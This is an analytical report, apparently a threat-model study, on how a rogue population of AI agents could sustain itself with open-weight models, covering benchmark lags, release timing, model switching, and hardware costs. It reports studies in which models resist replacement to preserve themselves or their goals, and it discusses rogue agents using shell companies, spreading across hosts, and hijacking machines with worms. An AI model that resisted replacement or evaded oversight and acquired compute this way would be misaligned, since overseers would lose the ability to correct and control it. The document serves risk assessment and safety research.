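A lag of four months can mean a large difference in results. ExploitBench measures how powerful an attack a model can build from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 achieved 21% of the available goals, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. CAISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them than the scores suggest. GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test refusals.

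A third estimate, from earlier in 2026, compares models by the length of the hacking tasks they can complete. Researchers estimated how long each task takes a human, with help from ten security professionals, then found the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. By this measure, Z.ai's GLM-5 trailed the closed frontier by 5.7 months, according to 4o4-ai, which cites Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI.

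The newest estimate concerns GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026 without immediately releasing the weights. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of Epoch's index built only from hacking benchmarks. GLM-5.3 is the best open model on that index and matches closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. If Barry counted back from the August announcement, those closed models date from January or February, before the jumps in April.

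Single benchmarks give a very different impression of the same model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 showed no lag on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, where its score of 84.5% put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it came third behind those two models, but the comparison covered only models that Z.ai had chosen to test. Barry's estimate of 6 to 7 months deserves more weight, because a model that excels at one benchmark is less likely to top an index that combines many.

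Lower prices partly make up for the lag. AISI calculates that a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Claude run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help when one success is enough, as in a search for poorly protected servers, but not when the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

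There are fewer measurements of single skills outside hacking. In one test, models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and answer questions about the assembly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result published in September 2026, which found that the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months and that open models trailed by about seven months.

### What the benchmarks miss

Most of these estimates rest partly on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read. A developer can train a model on those questions, or on very similar ones, which raises its score by more than its general ability. Epoch gives this as one reason its own estimate may be too low, since open models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks.

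How far open models trail closed ones appears to depend heavily on whether the benchmark is private or public. Across 17 benchmarks, open models reach a given score roughly 8 to 10 months after the first closed model on the private ones, and 4 to 6 months after on the public ones. However, to keep private questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty installation can lower a model's score without anyone noticing.

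CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 avoid that problem. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its setup. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, GLM-5.2 fixed 75% and GPT-5.5 fixed 81%. On PortBench, a private benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6. The two benchmarks test different kinds of work, so training on public questions may not fully explain why the gap is wider on PortBench.

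The evidence on long tasks is less clear. AISI found a larger lag on its simulated networks than on its short tasks, which would hold back a rogue agent that has to work for weeks without help. But Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months also comes from data on long tasks, and it is no larger than the usual estimates. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, came first on several benchmarks of long-running agents, according to research by the analyst firm RedMonk, summarized in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. In the same research, K3 ranked third on SWE-bench Verified but only tenth on the Vals Index, which is closer to practical work. The larger lag AISI found on long tasks may be specific to hacking, or to the few networks it has built.

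Cloutier and colleagues also prefer Fable 5 to K3 for daily work in their own office, even though K3 may score higher on their set of benchmarks. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better harness and partly to how easily developers can train for public tests. A rogue agent would have to supply its own harness, so the first reason would apply to it too.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, further complicates the comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of them deny it. To the extent that it's true, the lag partly reflects how long copying takes. A copied model may do well on the kinds of question its developer collected answers to and worse on unfamiliar work, which would fit the results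 on private benchmarks. The lag would also depend on what closed developers do to prevent copying. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and closed models increasingly hide the reasoning that a copier would want to learn from.

These estimates all compare open models with closed models that the public can use or that testers have seen, but closed developers often have a better model in-house. Cloutier and colleagues write that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they estimate a delay of 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. They use these figures to argue that such delays are not new, so a long delay in 2026 can't by itself explain why open models seem to catch up faster. For a rogue population facing an AI company, the delay adds to the lag. With a six-month lag and a 114-day delay, the company's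 model would be nine or ten months ahead of the population's.

### The release cadence

Six open models set a record on Epoch's index between May 2025 and May 2026. The table gives each model's score, its improvement on the previous record, and how long before its release a closed model reached that score.

| Open model | Released | ECI | Step | Days since last record | Closed model already at that level | Lag on release day |
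|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 142.19 | – | – | o1 | 162 days |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 25 July 2025 | 145.81 | +3.62 | 58 | o3 | 100 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.46 | +0.65 | 129 | o3 | 229 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.22 | +1.76 | 57 | GPT-5 | 173 days |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.94 | +1.72 | 70 | GPT-5 | 243 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 | +1.66 | 13 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days |

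Epoch's table leaves the access category for GLM-5.1 blank. Without that model, K2.6 would be a single 3.4-point step after an 83-day wait.

Open models set a new record every 65 days on average, typically by a little under two points, though the waits ranged from under two weeks to more than four months. In the year from R1-0528 to 28 May 2026, the best open score rose by 9.4 points, while the best closed score rose by 12.1, from o3's 147.27 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 159.35. Up to the day K2.6 came out, the best open score rose at a rate of 10.5 points a year and the best closed score at 11.7. The scores are too uncertain to show that closed models were pulling away, since K2.6's score could plausibly lie anywhere between 148 and 159, but they give no sign that open models were gaining ground in that year.

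The lag grows daily until an open model matches a more recent closed one, then drops. It was 100 days when Qwen3-235B-2507 came out in July 2025, and it grew through the autumn. DeepSeek-V3.2 set a new record for open models in December but did not shorten the lag, because it still scored below o3, like the Qwen model. The lag reached 285 days by 26 January, and Kimi K2.5 cut it to 173 the next day. It rose again to 255 days by 19 April, before K2.6 reduced it to 153. Averaged over every day of Epoch's window, the lag was about seven months, slightly more than Epoch's strict figure of six.

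This way of measuring the lag is sensitive to tiny differences in score. GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, just short of GPT-5's 150.00, so the lag stayed at 243 days. Another tenth of a point would have put it ahead of GPT-5 and shortened the lag by months. Differences that small are far inside the margin of error, so Epoch has good reason to count near-ties, even if its 5% rule is generous.

A rogue population would see the same pattern with a delay. If it took a month to adopt K2.6, it would have started using the model on 20 May, when the lag had already grown back to 183 days. A population with ample hardware that adopted the July 2025 record-setter would have gained nothing more until it adopted the December record-setter.

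Individual developers release models more regularly than the dates of record-setting models suggest. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-4.7, GLM-5, GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, one every 59 days on average, and only some of them beat the best open model of the day. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes Z.ai's pace mainly to skill and experience, since its line of models dates to March 2021, earlier than almost any other developer's. Several companies have schedules like this, so new open models keep coming out even when one company is delayed.

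GLM-5.2 followed K2.6 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the best open model at that point. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and RedMonk found it level with GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, which implies a lag of about three months. GLM-5.3 followed in August. Mozilla put the gap on Epoch's index at five points on 1 September, down from an average of eight in the spring. At the closed models' pace of 14 points a year, five points is a little over four months of progress.

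A rogue agent can't use a newly announced open model until its weights are available. RedMonk found that the delay between announcement and release has grown overall, and that the reasons for it have shifted from safety reviews towards commercial decisions. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but released those of Llama 3.1 96 days after the announcement. Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones can therefore be months too short for anyone who needs the weights, if they use the date an open model was announced.

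Two large open models came out around the start of November. Mistral, a French company, published an improved version of its trillion-parameter Large 4. According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), Mistral improved on an earlier preview with three more weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Developers can evidently improve a model fairly quickly without training a new one from scratch. In the same week, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark and that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed again.

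The gap between open and closed models then widened. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the next closed releases: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three Gemini 4 models from Google between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Later that month, Tom's Hardware described Chinese developers as falling behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

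On 1 September, the best open model was only three points behind on an earlier version of that index, according to Mozilla. The new closed models account for some of the increase since then. Artificial Analysis has also rebuilt the index so that developers can't train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS. If open models had relied on such training more than closed ones, the rebuild alone would have widened the gap. The published scores don't show how much each cause contributed.

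Dborin's line reached zero on 3 December 2026. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, happened to publish *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* the same day. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Kimi's 93-day lag is at the short end of the estimates. It is compatible with an 18-point gap, because a big improvement in closed models widens the gap in points immediately but lengthens the lag only as weeks pass without an open model that matches it.

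Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag of Chinese models could grow to as much as nine months, because of stronger defences against distillation and tighter US rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because of the chip rules. Chinese companies may find other chips, as DeepSeek is trying to do with Huawei's. The rules also don't apply to Mistral or Amazon, so even if Moonshot and its Chinese rivals stopped improving, a rogue population could still move to later models from companies like these. On Raschka's count, that would put it about three months further behind if Ergo were the best of them.

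## Whether a rogue agent could and would switch models

To keep up with the best open models, a rogue population would sometimes have to switch to a different developer's model, for instance from Moonshot's to Mistral's. An agent might be unable to switch, or able but unwilling. Software companies change models routinely, so there is decent evidence on how hard the work is. There is much less evidence on willingness, and it consists mostly of arguments and models' answers to hypothetical questions.

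### The work of changing models

An agent runs an open-weight model with inference software, a program that loads the weights onto the GPUs and handles requests. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) ran open models from several developers with one such program, vLLM. If a new model has an unusual internal design, the agent may have to write the code to support it or wait for someone else to do so.

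Developers usually publish the correct format for a model's instructions and tool calls along with its weights. An agent that used the wrong format might get worse answers without any error message.

Rewriting prompts and retesting take longer. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio does it. Staff run a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrite the prompts for the tasks it fails, and repeat until it passes them all. They then check that the product's existing work still runs properly. Tursio's first switch to a new model took a couple of months, and this procedure cut later ones to a couple of weeks. The company planned to have a language model rewrite the prompts, as a rogue agent would from the start.

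*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) warns that a good model can look bad when testers use a prompt that suits another model. But the old model's results show what quality is acceptable, and a rogue agent would have those results too.

An agent's notes are easy to copy, but a new model may not use them as well as the model that wrote them. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) raises this problem and cites earlier work in which passing one agent's memory directly to another lowered performance. The new model can't always write fresh notes, because the original records may be gone. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) tests agents that change models partway through a series of tasks, with the earlier history handed over in full, pruned or summarised.

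The new model might also refuse some of the agent's work. Migliarini and colleagues cite research suggesting that safety training often adds only a shallow layer of refusals and leaves the underlying abilities in place. People already share copies of models with that layer removed, so the agent might only need to download one of those instead.

### How long ordinary users take

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that had switched away from models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and matched 5,139 code changes to an official retirement. The companies gave between two weeks' and a year's notice, but an estimated 82% of the switches came after the shutdown date, when the application had already started failing.

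Switching models usually took little work. Applications that relied only on prompts needed a median of six added lines of code, while those that used fine-tuned models needed nearly 700. Most of the delay therefore probably came from inattention, and a harness that checked for new models every day would avoid it. A rogue agent that had fine-tuned its model would have more work to redo.

Kim's figures cover forced moves off closed models, so they don't show how soon people adopt a better open one. Only 8% of the moves were to a different provider, which a rogue agent would often have to do. Still, switching takes a few lines of code for a simple agent and a couple of weeks for a complicated product, so an adoption delay of one month looks reasonable. Criminals may be a closer guide to how a rogue agent would act than businesses are, since criminals don't have to keep customers happy.

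### Why an agent might decline

An agent "wants" something here if its actions work towards it. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable agents with very different goals would adopt some of the same subgoals. One was self-preservation, because an agent that has been switched off can't achieve anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* in 2014.

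The argument also applies to an agent's goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) states that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve it, since the goal is less likely to be achieved once the agent stops pursuing it. On this view, changing an agent's goal is much like shutting it down and installing a different agent. If a rogue agent's goals are in its weights, switching models would replace it with a different agent, which would also take over its money, passwords and machines.

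The same theory more often leads to the opposite prediction. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with nearly any goal. But in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that a stronger AI threatens the AI that made it for the same reasons that it threatens people.

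He imagines an AI that its developers reward for making paper clips. During training it comes to value bending metal, which is how it earned the reward. It then trains a stronger successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting instead. The factory makes more paper clips as a result, but the original AI now has to compete with a more powerful AI for metal. Even an exact copy could be a rival if each AI values only the metal it bends itself.

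Salib argues that whether an AI would choose to improve itself depends on which of three abilities it acquires first: improving itself, recognising the danger of a successor with different goals, or giving a successor the right goals. He thinks recognising the danger is the easiest and controlling the successor's goals the hardest. If so, an AI would understand the risk before it could improve itself, and would hold off until it had solved the alignment problem.

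Salib's argument that an AI would understand the danger first is weaker for passive upgrading. He reasons that an AI capable of advanced AI research must already know enough to see the danger, but an agent needs no such expertise to download a file, so it could start upgrading without ever considering what the new model's goals might be. This may not matter much in practice, because Salib found that GPT-4 could already explain the risk when asked.

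In another respect, passive upgrading makes the danger worse. Salib's AI at least trains its own successor, whereas a rogue agent takes whatever goals another developer's training produced. Keeping the old weights on disk offers limited protection because, as Salib argued in a reply to critics, a successor with different goals would not want to go back to the original. The agent would need a way to reverse the change that the new model could not control.

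### What models choose in tests

To test whether models resist replacement, Migliarini and colleagues gave each of 23 models the same upgrade decision twice, once as the current system facing replacement and once as the proposed replacement. The replacement's average benchmark score was up to five percentage points higher. A model counted as biased towards self-preservation when it rejected the upgrade as the current system but recommended it as the replacement.

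Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios. The rate was 51.5% for gpt-oss-120b and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bias was strongest when the improvement was under two points, and models often invented switching costs to justify staying. They resisted less when told the new model was a fine-tuned version of the old one. In a separate test with real models' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Google's Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time but Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time. An agent might therefore switch more readily to a new model from the same developer than to one from another developer.

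*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) tested whether a model's response to being replaced depends on what it takes itself to be. Hao and Ho fine-tuned five open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or its goal. The training text contained no preferences or plans. They then proposed to shut the model down, delete its parameters and give its work to an unrelated model.

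The original models approved this 58% of the time, compared with 18% for versions trained to identify with their weights and 52% for versions trained to identify with their goal. When the replacement was an identical copy running elsewhere, the original models approved 47% of the time, the versions trained to identify with their weights 74%, and those trained to identify with their goal 95%.

A passive upgrade falls between those two cases, because the new model has different weights but could receive the same written goal. Hao and Ho came close to testing this in another scenario, which replaced the model's weights and kept everything else, including its goal, the same. Versions trained to identify with their weights rejected the change 45 percentage points more often than the original models did, while those trained to identify with their goal rejected it less often. But the new weights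 performed no better than the old ones, so the models had nothing to gain by agreeing. Both scenarios also delete the old weights, which a rogue agent could keep. In both studies the models only answered questions about imaginary situations, so the results show that models can give answers consistent with goal preservation but don't show that an agent would act on them.

### Goals in files

An agent's goals may not depend much on its weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes agents like those built with OpenClaw, a popular free harness. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one such agent from another. In the essay's hypothetical example, an agent called BobClaw uses its owner's account to rent a server, installs OpenClaw there and copies over its text files. The new BobClaw has the same personality and roughly the same goals as the original, which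 did not copy any model weights.

According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, OpenClaw puts some of the files into the model's prompt at the start of each turn, and these include instructions to read others that contain the agent's persona and memories. A new model would receive the same text, so the agent could adopt a better model and keep its persona and memories. The essay notes that such agents can switch to any model or provider, which makes it harder for one AI company to stop them.

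*Persona self-replication experiment*, a post on LessWrong, disputes part of this. It reports that people who tried to move their AI companions from GPT-4o to other models generally got poor copies, because a persona also depends on the weights. The researchers took an "awakened" persona from Reddit and fine-tuned GPT-4o to support it. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the persona specified what a successor should preserve. The researchers then generated 50 conversations that matched this specification and fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on them.

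The original then had to pick its own answer from pairs in which the other answer came from the Llama version. It was right 52% of the time, no better than guessing. But the original was an unreliable judge, since it chose answers from ordinary GPT-4o with the persona's prompt over its own 78% of the time. The researchers did not run the same comparison for Llama with the prompt and no fine-tuning, so the result can't show how much the fine-tuning helped. Without the prompt, the fine-tuned Llama favoured the persona only slightly more than ordinary Llama did, which suggests that much of the effect came from the prompt. LessWrong's automatic screening rejected the post under its rule against AI-assisted writing.

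An agent's history can also carry a goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers had agents pursue profit for 15 steps and then told them to cut emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while models from the GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash families switched to cutting emissions at once. The model stayed the same throughout each run, so the experiment didn't test upgrading, but it suggests that if an agent has drifted from its written instructions, some new models would continue the drift and others would return to the instructions.

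### Keeping the old model in charge

An agent that doesn't trust a new model could use it as a tool. The old model would keep the goals, plans and passwords, and give the new one limited jobs such as writing a program. The LessWrong post proposes a similar division, in which an open model does the sensitive planning and a better closed model does narrow technical work. The post's experiment worked partly this way, since the persona relied on Claude for engineering help.

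This arrangement gives up some of the benefit, because the old model still chooses what to do and has to judge work it may not fully understand. The agent also needs enough memory to run both models. The new model could also harm the old one. In Salib's paper, a hypothetical paper clip AI builds a stronger system to collect steel, and that system starts dismantling the hardware the first AI runs on. A model that receives one small task at a time and has no passwords would have less opportunity to do this.

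### Selection within a population

Even if some agents refused every upgrade, they might not hold back the population as a whole. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that once agents spread widely, those best at surviving and copying themselves will become more common. Changes to their text files would act as mutations, while the underlying model would limit their capabilities. Agents that adopt better models would raise that limit.

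Suppose 1% of a population is willing to switch, and the number of switchers doubles every a days while the rest double every b days. The ratio of switchers to others after t days is

R(t) = (1/99) × 2^(t/a − t/b)

If switchers double every 30 days and the others every 60, the two groups are equal in size after about 13 months. If switchers double every 50 days instead, catching up takes more than five years. Selection therefore works quickly only if a better model makes an agent spread much faster. A larger model could even slow the switchers' spread, because each copy would cost more to run.

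A rogue agent will keep upgrading only if each new model is also willing to switch. If that willingness comes from the old model's weights, the new model may lack it and refuse the next upgrade, but a written instruction to use the best available model would pass to each successor. Salib thinks reluctant AIs could agree not to improve, partly because there might be very few of them. Such an agreement would be much harder to reach in a large rogue population launched by many different people. The selection argument remains untested because there is no known rogue population to observe.

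### One agent's decision

In a hypothetical case, an agent runs DeepSeek-V3.2, sells programming work and spends the income on servers. Moonshot then releases Kimi K2.6, which scores about five points higher on Epoch's index. The agent can afford to run either model, or both. As in any passive upgrade, its files carry over to the new model, but any fine-tuning of V3.2 does not.

| Account | What the agent keeps | What it loses | Likely choice | Evidence |
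|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its goals lie in V3.2's weights | Nothing that matters to its goals, unless K2.6 shares them | Its goals and control of its assets | Stay with V3.2 | Argument, plus models' answers to hypothetical questions |
| Its goals lie in its files | Its instructions, memories and most of its persona | Habits that V3.2 learned in training | Test K2.6, then switch | One small persona experiment that included fine-tuning, plus models' answers to hypothetical questions |
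| V3.2 directs K2.6 | Its goals and control of its assets | K2.6's better planning, and memory for a second model | Run both | A stronger model as helper in the same experiment; no test over long work |
| Selection decides | Its goals, if it refuses | Its share of the population | Other agents switch | Argument only |

V3.2 showed self-preservation bias in 39.9% of Migliarini and colleagues' scenarios, so an agent running on it could plausibly refuse to switch models if nobody has told it what to do. An instruction to accept replacement could make refusal less likely. In the same study, such an instruction reduced the bias rate from 76.6% to 32.1% in Qwen3-30B, and from 33.2% to 3.2% in the version trained to reason at length. Someone who wanted to launch a lasting rogue agent could put a similar instruction in its files.

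## The hardware the largest open models need

To switch to a new open model, an agent needs a machine that can run it. Some open models of 2026 run on a gaming computer, while others need servers that rent for tens of thousands of dollars a month. Most of the difference comes from how much memory each model needs.

### Memory and speed

A model runs at a useful speed only if all its weights fit in GPU memory. If it has P parameters and each takes up b bits, the weights need

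P × b / 8 bytes

Many developers publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. Quantization means storing them with fewer bits, so 8-bit weights take half the memory and 4-bit weights take a quarter. The loss of quality seems small down to 4 bits. Phala, a hosting company, tested a version of GLM-5.2 with most of its weights at 4 bits. That version scored 90.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 91.2% for the original.

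The model also needs working memory for the text it is handling, and the amount grows with every token (a word or part of a word) and every task it works on at once. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-27B*, which reproduces Alibaba's model card, gives enough detail to calculate it. Of the model's 64 layers, 16 store data on every earlier token. Each of these stores two sets of 4 × 256 numbers per token, for a total of 32,768 numbers across the 16 layers. At 8 bits per number, a task with 128K (131,072) tokens of text takes up 4.3 GB. Alibaba recommends allowing for at least that much text in complex work. FriendliAI reports a test in which four gaming cards held just over a million tokens in about 34 GB, within about 2% of the amount calculated this way.

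Speed depends on how fast the GPU can read its own memory. To write one token, it has to read every parameter that the token uses. If it reads W bytes a second and the model uses A parameters per token, one agent can get at most

W / (A × b / 8) tokens per second

A is often much smaller than P. The largest open models are "mixture-of-experts" models, which divide most of their weights into many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 per token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Its active parameters, the ones it uses for a given token, number 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion. The rest still have to be in memory because the next token may need different experts. Mixture-of-experts models therefore need a lot of memory relative to their speed.

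### Three open models

Qwen3.6-27B needs 13.5 GB for its weights at 4 bits, or a few gigabytes more in practice because some parts usually stay at higher precision. An RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, has 32 GB, which leaves room after the weights for about three tasks with 128K tokens each. The card reads about 1.8 TB from memory per second, and the model uses all its parameters for every token, so it can generate at most about 130 tokens per second.

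GLM-5.3 is far larger. Z.ai's model card lists 753 billion parameters, most of them published at 8 bits, and the files come to about 756 GB. A server with eight Nvidia H200 processors, each with 141 GB of memory, has 1,128 GB in total, so the model fits with room for working memory. vLLM's *GLM 5.1 FP8* gives a minimum of 893 GB for an earlier model of about the same size, roughly a fifth more than the weights alone. The 16-bit version of GLM-5.3 would take about 1.5 TB and need more than one server, while a mostly 4-bit version takes 465 GB, according to vLLM's *GLM 5.3*.

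GLM-5.3 has 39 billion active parameters. Eight H200s together read about 38 TB a second, so the formula gives a ceiling of nearly 1,000 tokens per second. Z.ai cites measured speeds of 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 as a commercial service and 40 for Kimi K3. The formula leaves out a good deal, such as the time the processors spend exchanging results after each layer.

Kimi K3 does not fit on that server. It would need 1.4 TB at exactly 4 bits per parameter, but the published files take up 1.56 TB (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) because some parts of the model are at higher precision. An agent could run it on two H200 servers, or on one server with Nvidia's newer B300 processors, which have more memory. Moonshot's recommendation of 64 or more processors is for companies that want to serve many customers efficiently.

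Compression can also fit Kimi K3 on one server with eight H200s. By 5 August 2026, nine days after Moonshot released the weights, QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* offered a version whose experts average 2.5 bits per parameter. It takes up 965 GB and generates 57 tokens per second on that server for a single user. With 64 users at once, the total rises to between 800 and 900 tokens per second, or about 13 each, because the server can read weights once and use them for several users' tokens.

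QuantTrio has not run any benchmarks on this version, so nobody knows how much ability it lost. The experts in most layers are stored at 2 bits, and QuantTrio measured about ten times as much error in the weights at 2 bits as at 4. An agent that adopted this version would need to test it carefully against a smaller model at full quality.

### What a running copy costs

H200 rental prices vary widely. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* lists one processor at $3.49 an hour from Hyperbolic itself, and a server with eight at $50.44 an hour from CoreWeave, a larger cloud company. Akash Network, which also rents out computing power, found on-demand prices of up to $10.60 an hour per processor in August 2026. At about 730 hours a month, eight H200s cost about $20,400 a month from Hyperbolic and $36,800 from CoreWeave. Two such servers, enough for Kimi K3 as published, would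 cost twice as much.

A single H100, an older GPU, is more than enough to run Qwen3.6-27B. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists prices from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour.

The cost per agent depends on how many agents can share one copy of the model, which depends on how much working memory each one uses. The table assumes each agent keeps 128K tokens of text in memory.

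| Model | Weights | Rented hardware | Monthly cost per copy | Agents per copy | Monthly cost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits | 14 GB | One H100 | $1,100–5,100 | About 12 | $90–420 |
| GLM-5.3 at 8 bits | 756 GB | Eight H200s | $20,400–36,800 | At most 7 | $2,900–5,300 or more |
| Kimi K3 at 2.5 bits | 965 GB | Eight H200s | $20,400–36,800 | About 5 | $4,100–7,400 |

The limit of seven agents for GLM-5.3 follows from vLLM's advice to use processors with more memory for the model's full context of about a million tokens, which would be enough for eight agents with 128K tokens each. In vLLM's *GLM 5.2*, a server with eight AMD MI350X processors had room for 2.2 million tokens, enough for 16 such agents. More agents can also share a model if each keeps less text in memory. If 64 agents shared the compressed Kimi K3, each would cost between $320 and $575 a month but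 have room for only about 11,000 tokens.

A rogue population therefore has to choose between having more agents and having more capable ones. The agents in METR's scenario earn more than $100 million a year from fraud. At the lowest prices above, $100 million a year would pay for about 2,900 agents on GLM-5.3 or about 92,000 on Qwen3.6-27B, and the larger number is close to the 100,000 agents in Ånestrand's forecast for November 2026. A population that moved all its agents from Qwen3.6-27B to GLM-5.3 would shrink by about 97% unless the agents also earned much more money with the better model.

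Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median hourly price of the latest generation of processors rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Part of the rise may come from changes in which processors providers offered. The median for the previous generation, which includes the H100 and H200, rose less, from $1.35 to $1.60.

### Renting, buying access or stealing

Renting a server gives an agent the most control. The cloud company sees the payments and network traffic but normally has no reason to read what the model writes. The agent still has to open an account, pay and get past any identity checks, perhaps with a shell company, as METR suggested. There is little public evidence on how strictly cloud companies check customers. A new customer who wants eight H200s for months is likely to attract more attention than one who wants a single H100. The customer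 may also be unable to get them, since SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described clusters as very hard to rent in April 2026.

An agent could instead pay a commercial host that already runs the model, so it wouldn't need the memory to run the model itself. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens that K3 writes, $3 per million new tokens it reads and $0.30 per million tokens it has read before, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps a day, and at each step it rereads 50,000 tokens of its history, reads 1,000 new ones and writes 500. It would pay $15 a day for rereading, $3 for reading new text and $7.50 for writing, or about $780 a month.

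At that rate, renting a server for the compressed K3 would be cheaper than using a host only if at least 27 agents shared it, or 48 at CoreWeave's price. The server could hold the histories of only about 14 agents at a time, so they would have to take turns. Small groups of rogue agents would save money by using a host, and they would get the uncompressed model.

But a host can read every request and close the account, much as the developer of a closed model can. Other companies can offer the same open model, so an agent could spread its work over several hosts, though their terms may differ. Featherless' *Kimi K3* (2026) lists a limit of 32,000 tokens, which is too short for the agent in this example. Hosted access also makes the population's survival depend on companies that authorities can contact. If every host stopped serving rogue agents, the agents would need their own machines.

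A rogue agent that hijacks machines doesn't have to pay for them or pass an identity check. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes a worm that, in a closed test network, ran an open model on the GPUs of machines it had taken over and let infected machines without GPUs use it. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so their results can't show how long the owners of real machines would take to notice it.

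Owners would probably detect a rogue agent much sooner on expensive hardware. A server with eight H200s earns its owner between $28 and $50 an hour, so a company is likely to notice if someone else is using it. Gaming computers are far more numerous, and most have no professional monitoring, though their owners may notice noise, heat or slow games. Owners also often switch these computers off.

Many hijacked gaming computers could run a large model together, but each agent would be very slow. Kimi K3's files alone would fill the memory of 49 RTX 5090s, and the model would need more for working memory. Each token has to pass through all the layers in order, so it would travel from house to house. If each trip took 20 milliseconds, one token would take about a second, whereas QuantTrio's single server generates 57 tokens a second. The group could raise its total output by working on many tasks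 at once. Whenever someone switched off a computer, the rest would have to wait until a spare took over.

### How long small models take to catch up

Because of these costs, only rogue agents with server hardware can use the best open models soon after release. Those on common hardware have to wait until a small model reaches the same level.

Epoch AI estimated that wait in August 2025 and found that the best models able to run on a single gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, its data show that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, a model with only 31 billion parameters released on 29 July 2025, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. That was one point more than OpenAI's o1, released just under eight months earlier on 5 December 2024.

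Epoch warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Three of its four measures consisted mainly of separate questions or short conversations, while a rogue agent has to work for days and recover from its own mistakes. Epoch had published no newer estimate for consumer hardware by late November 2026.

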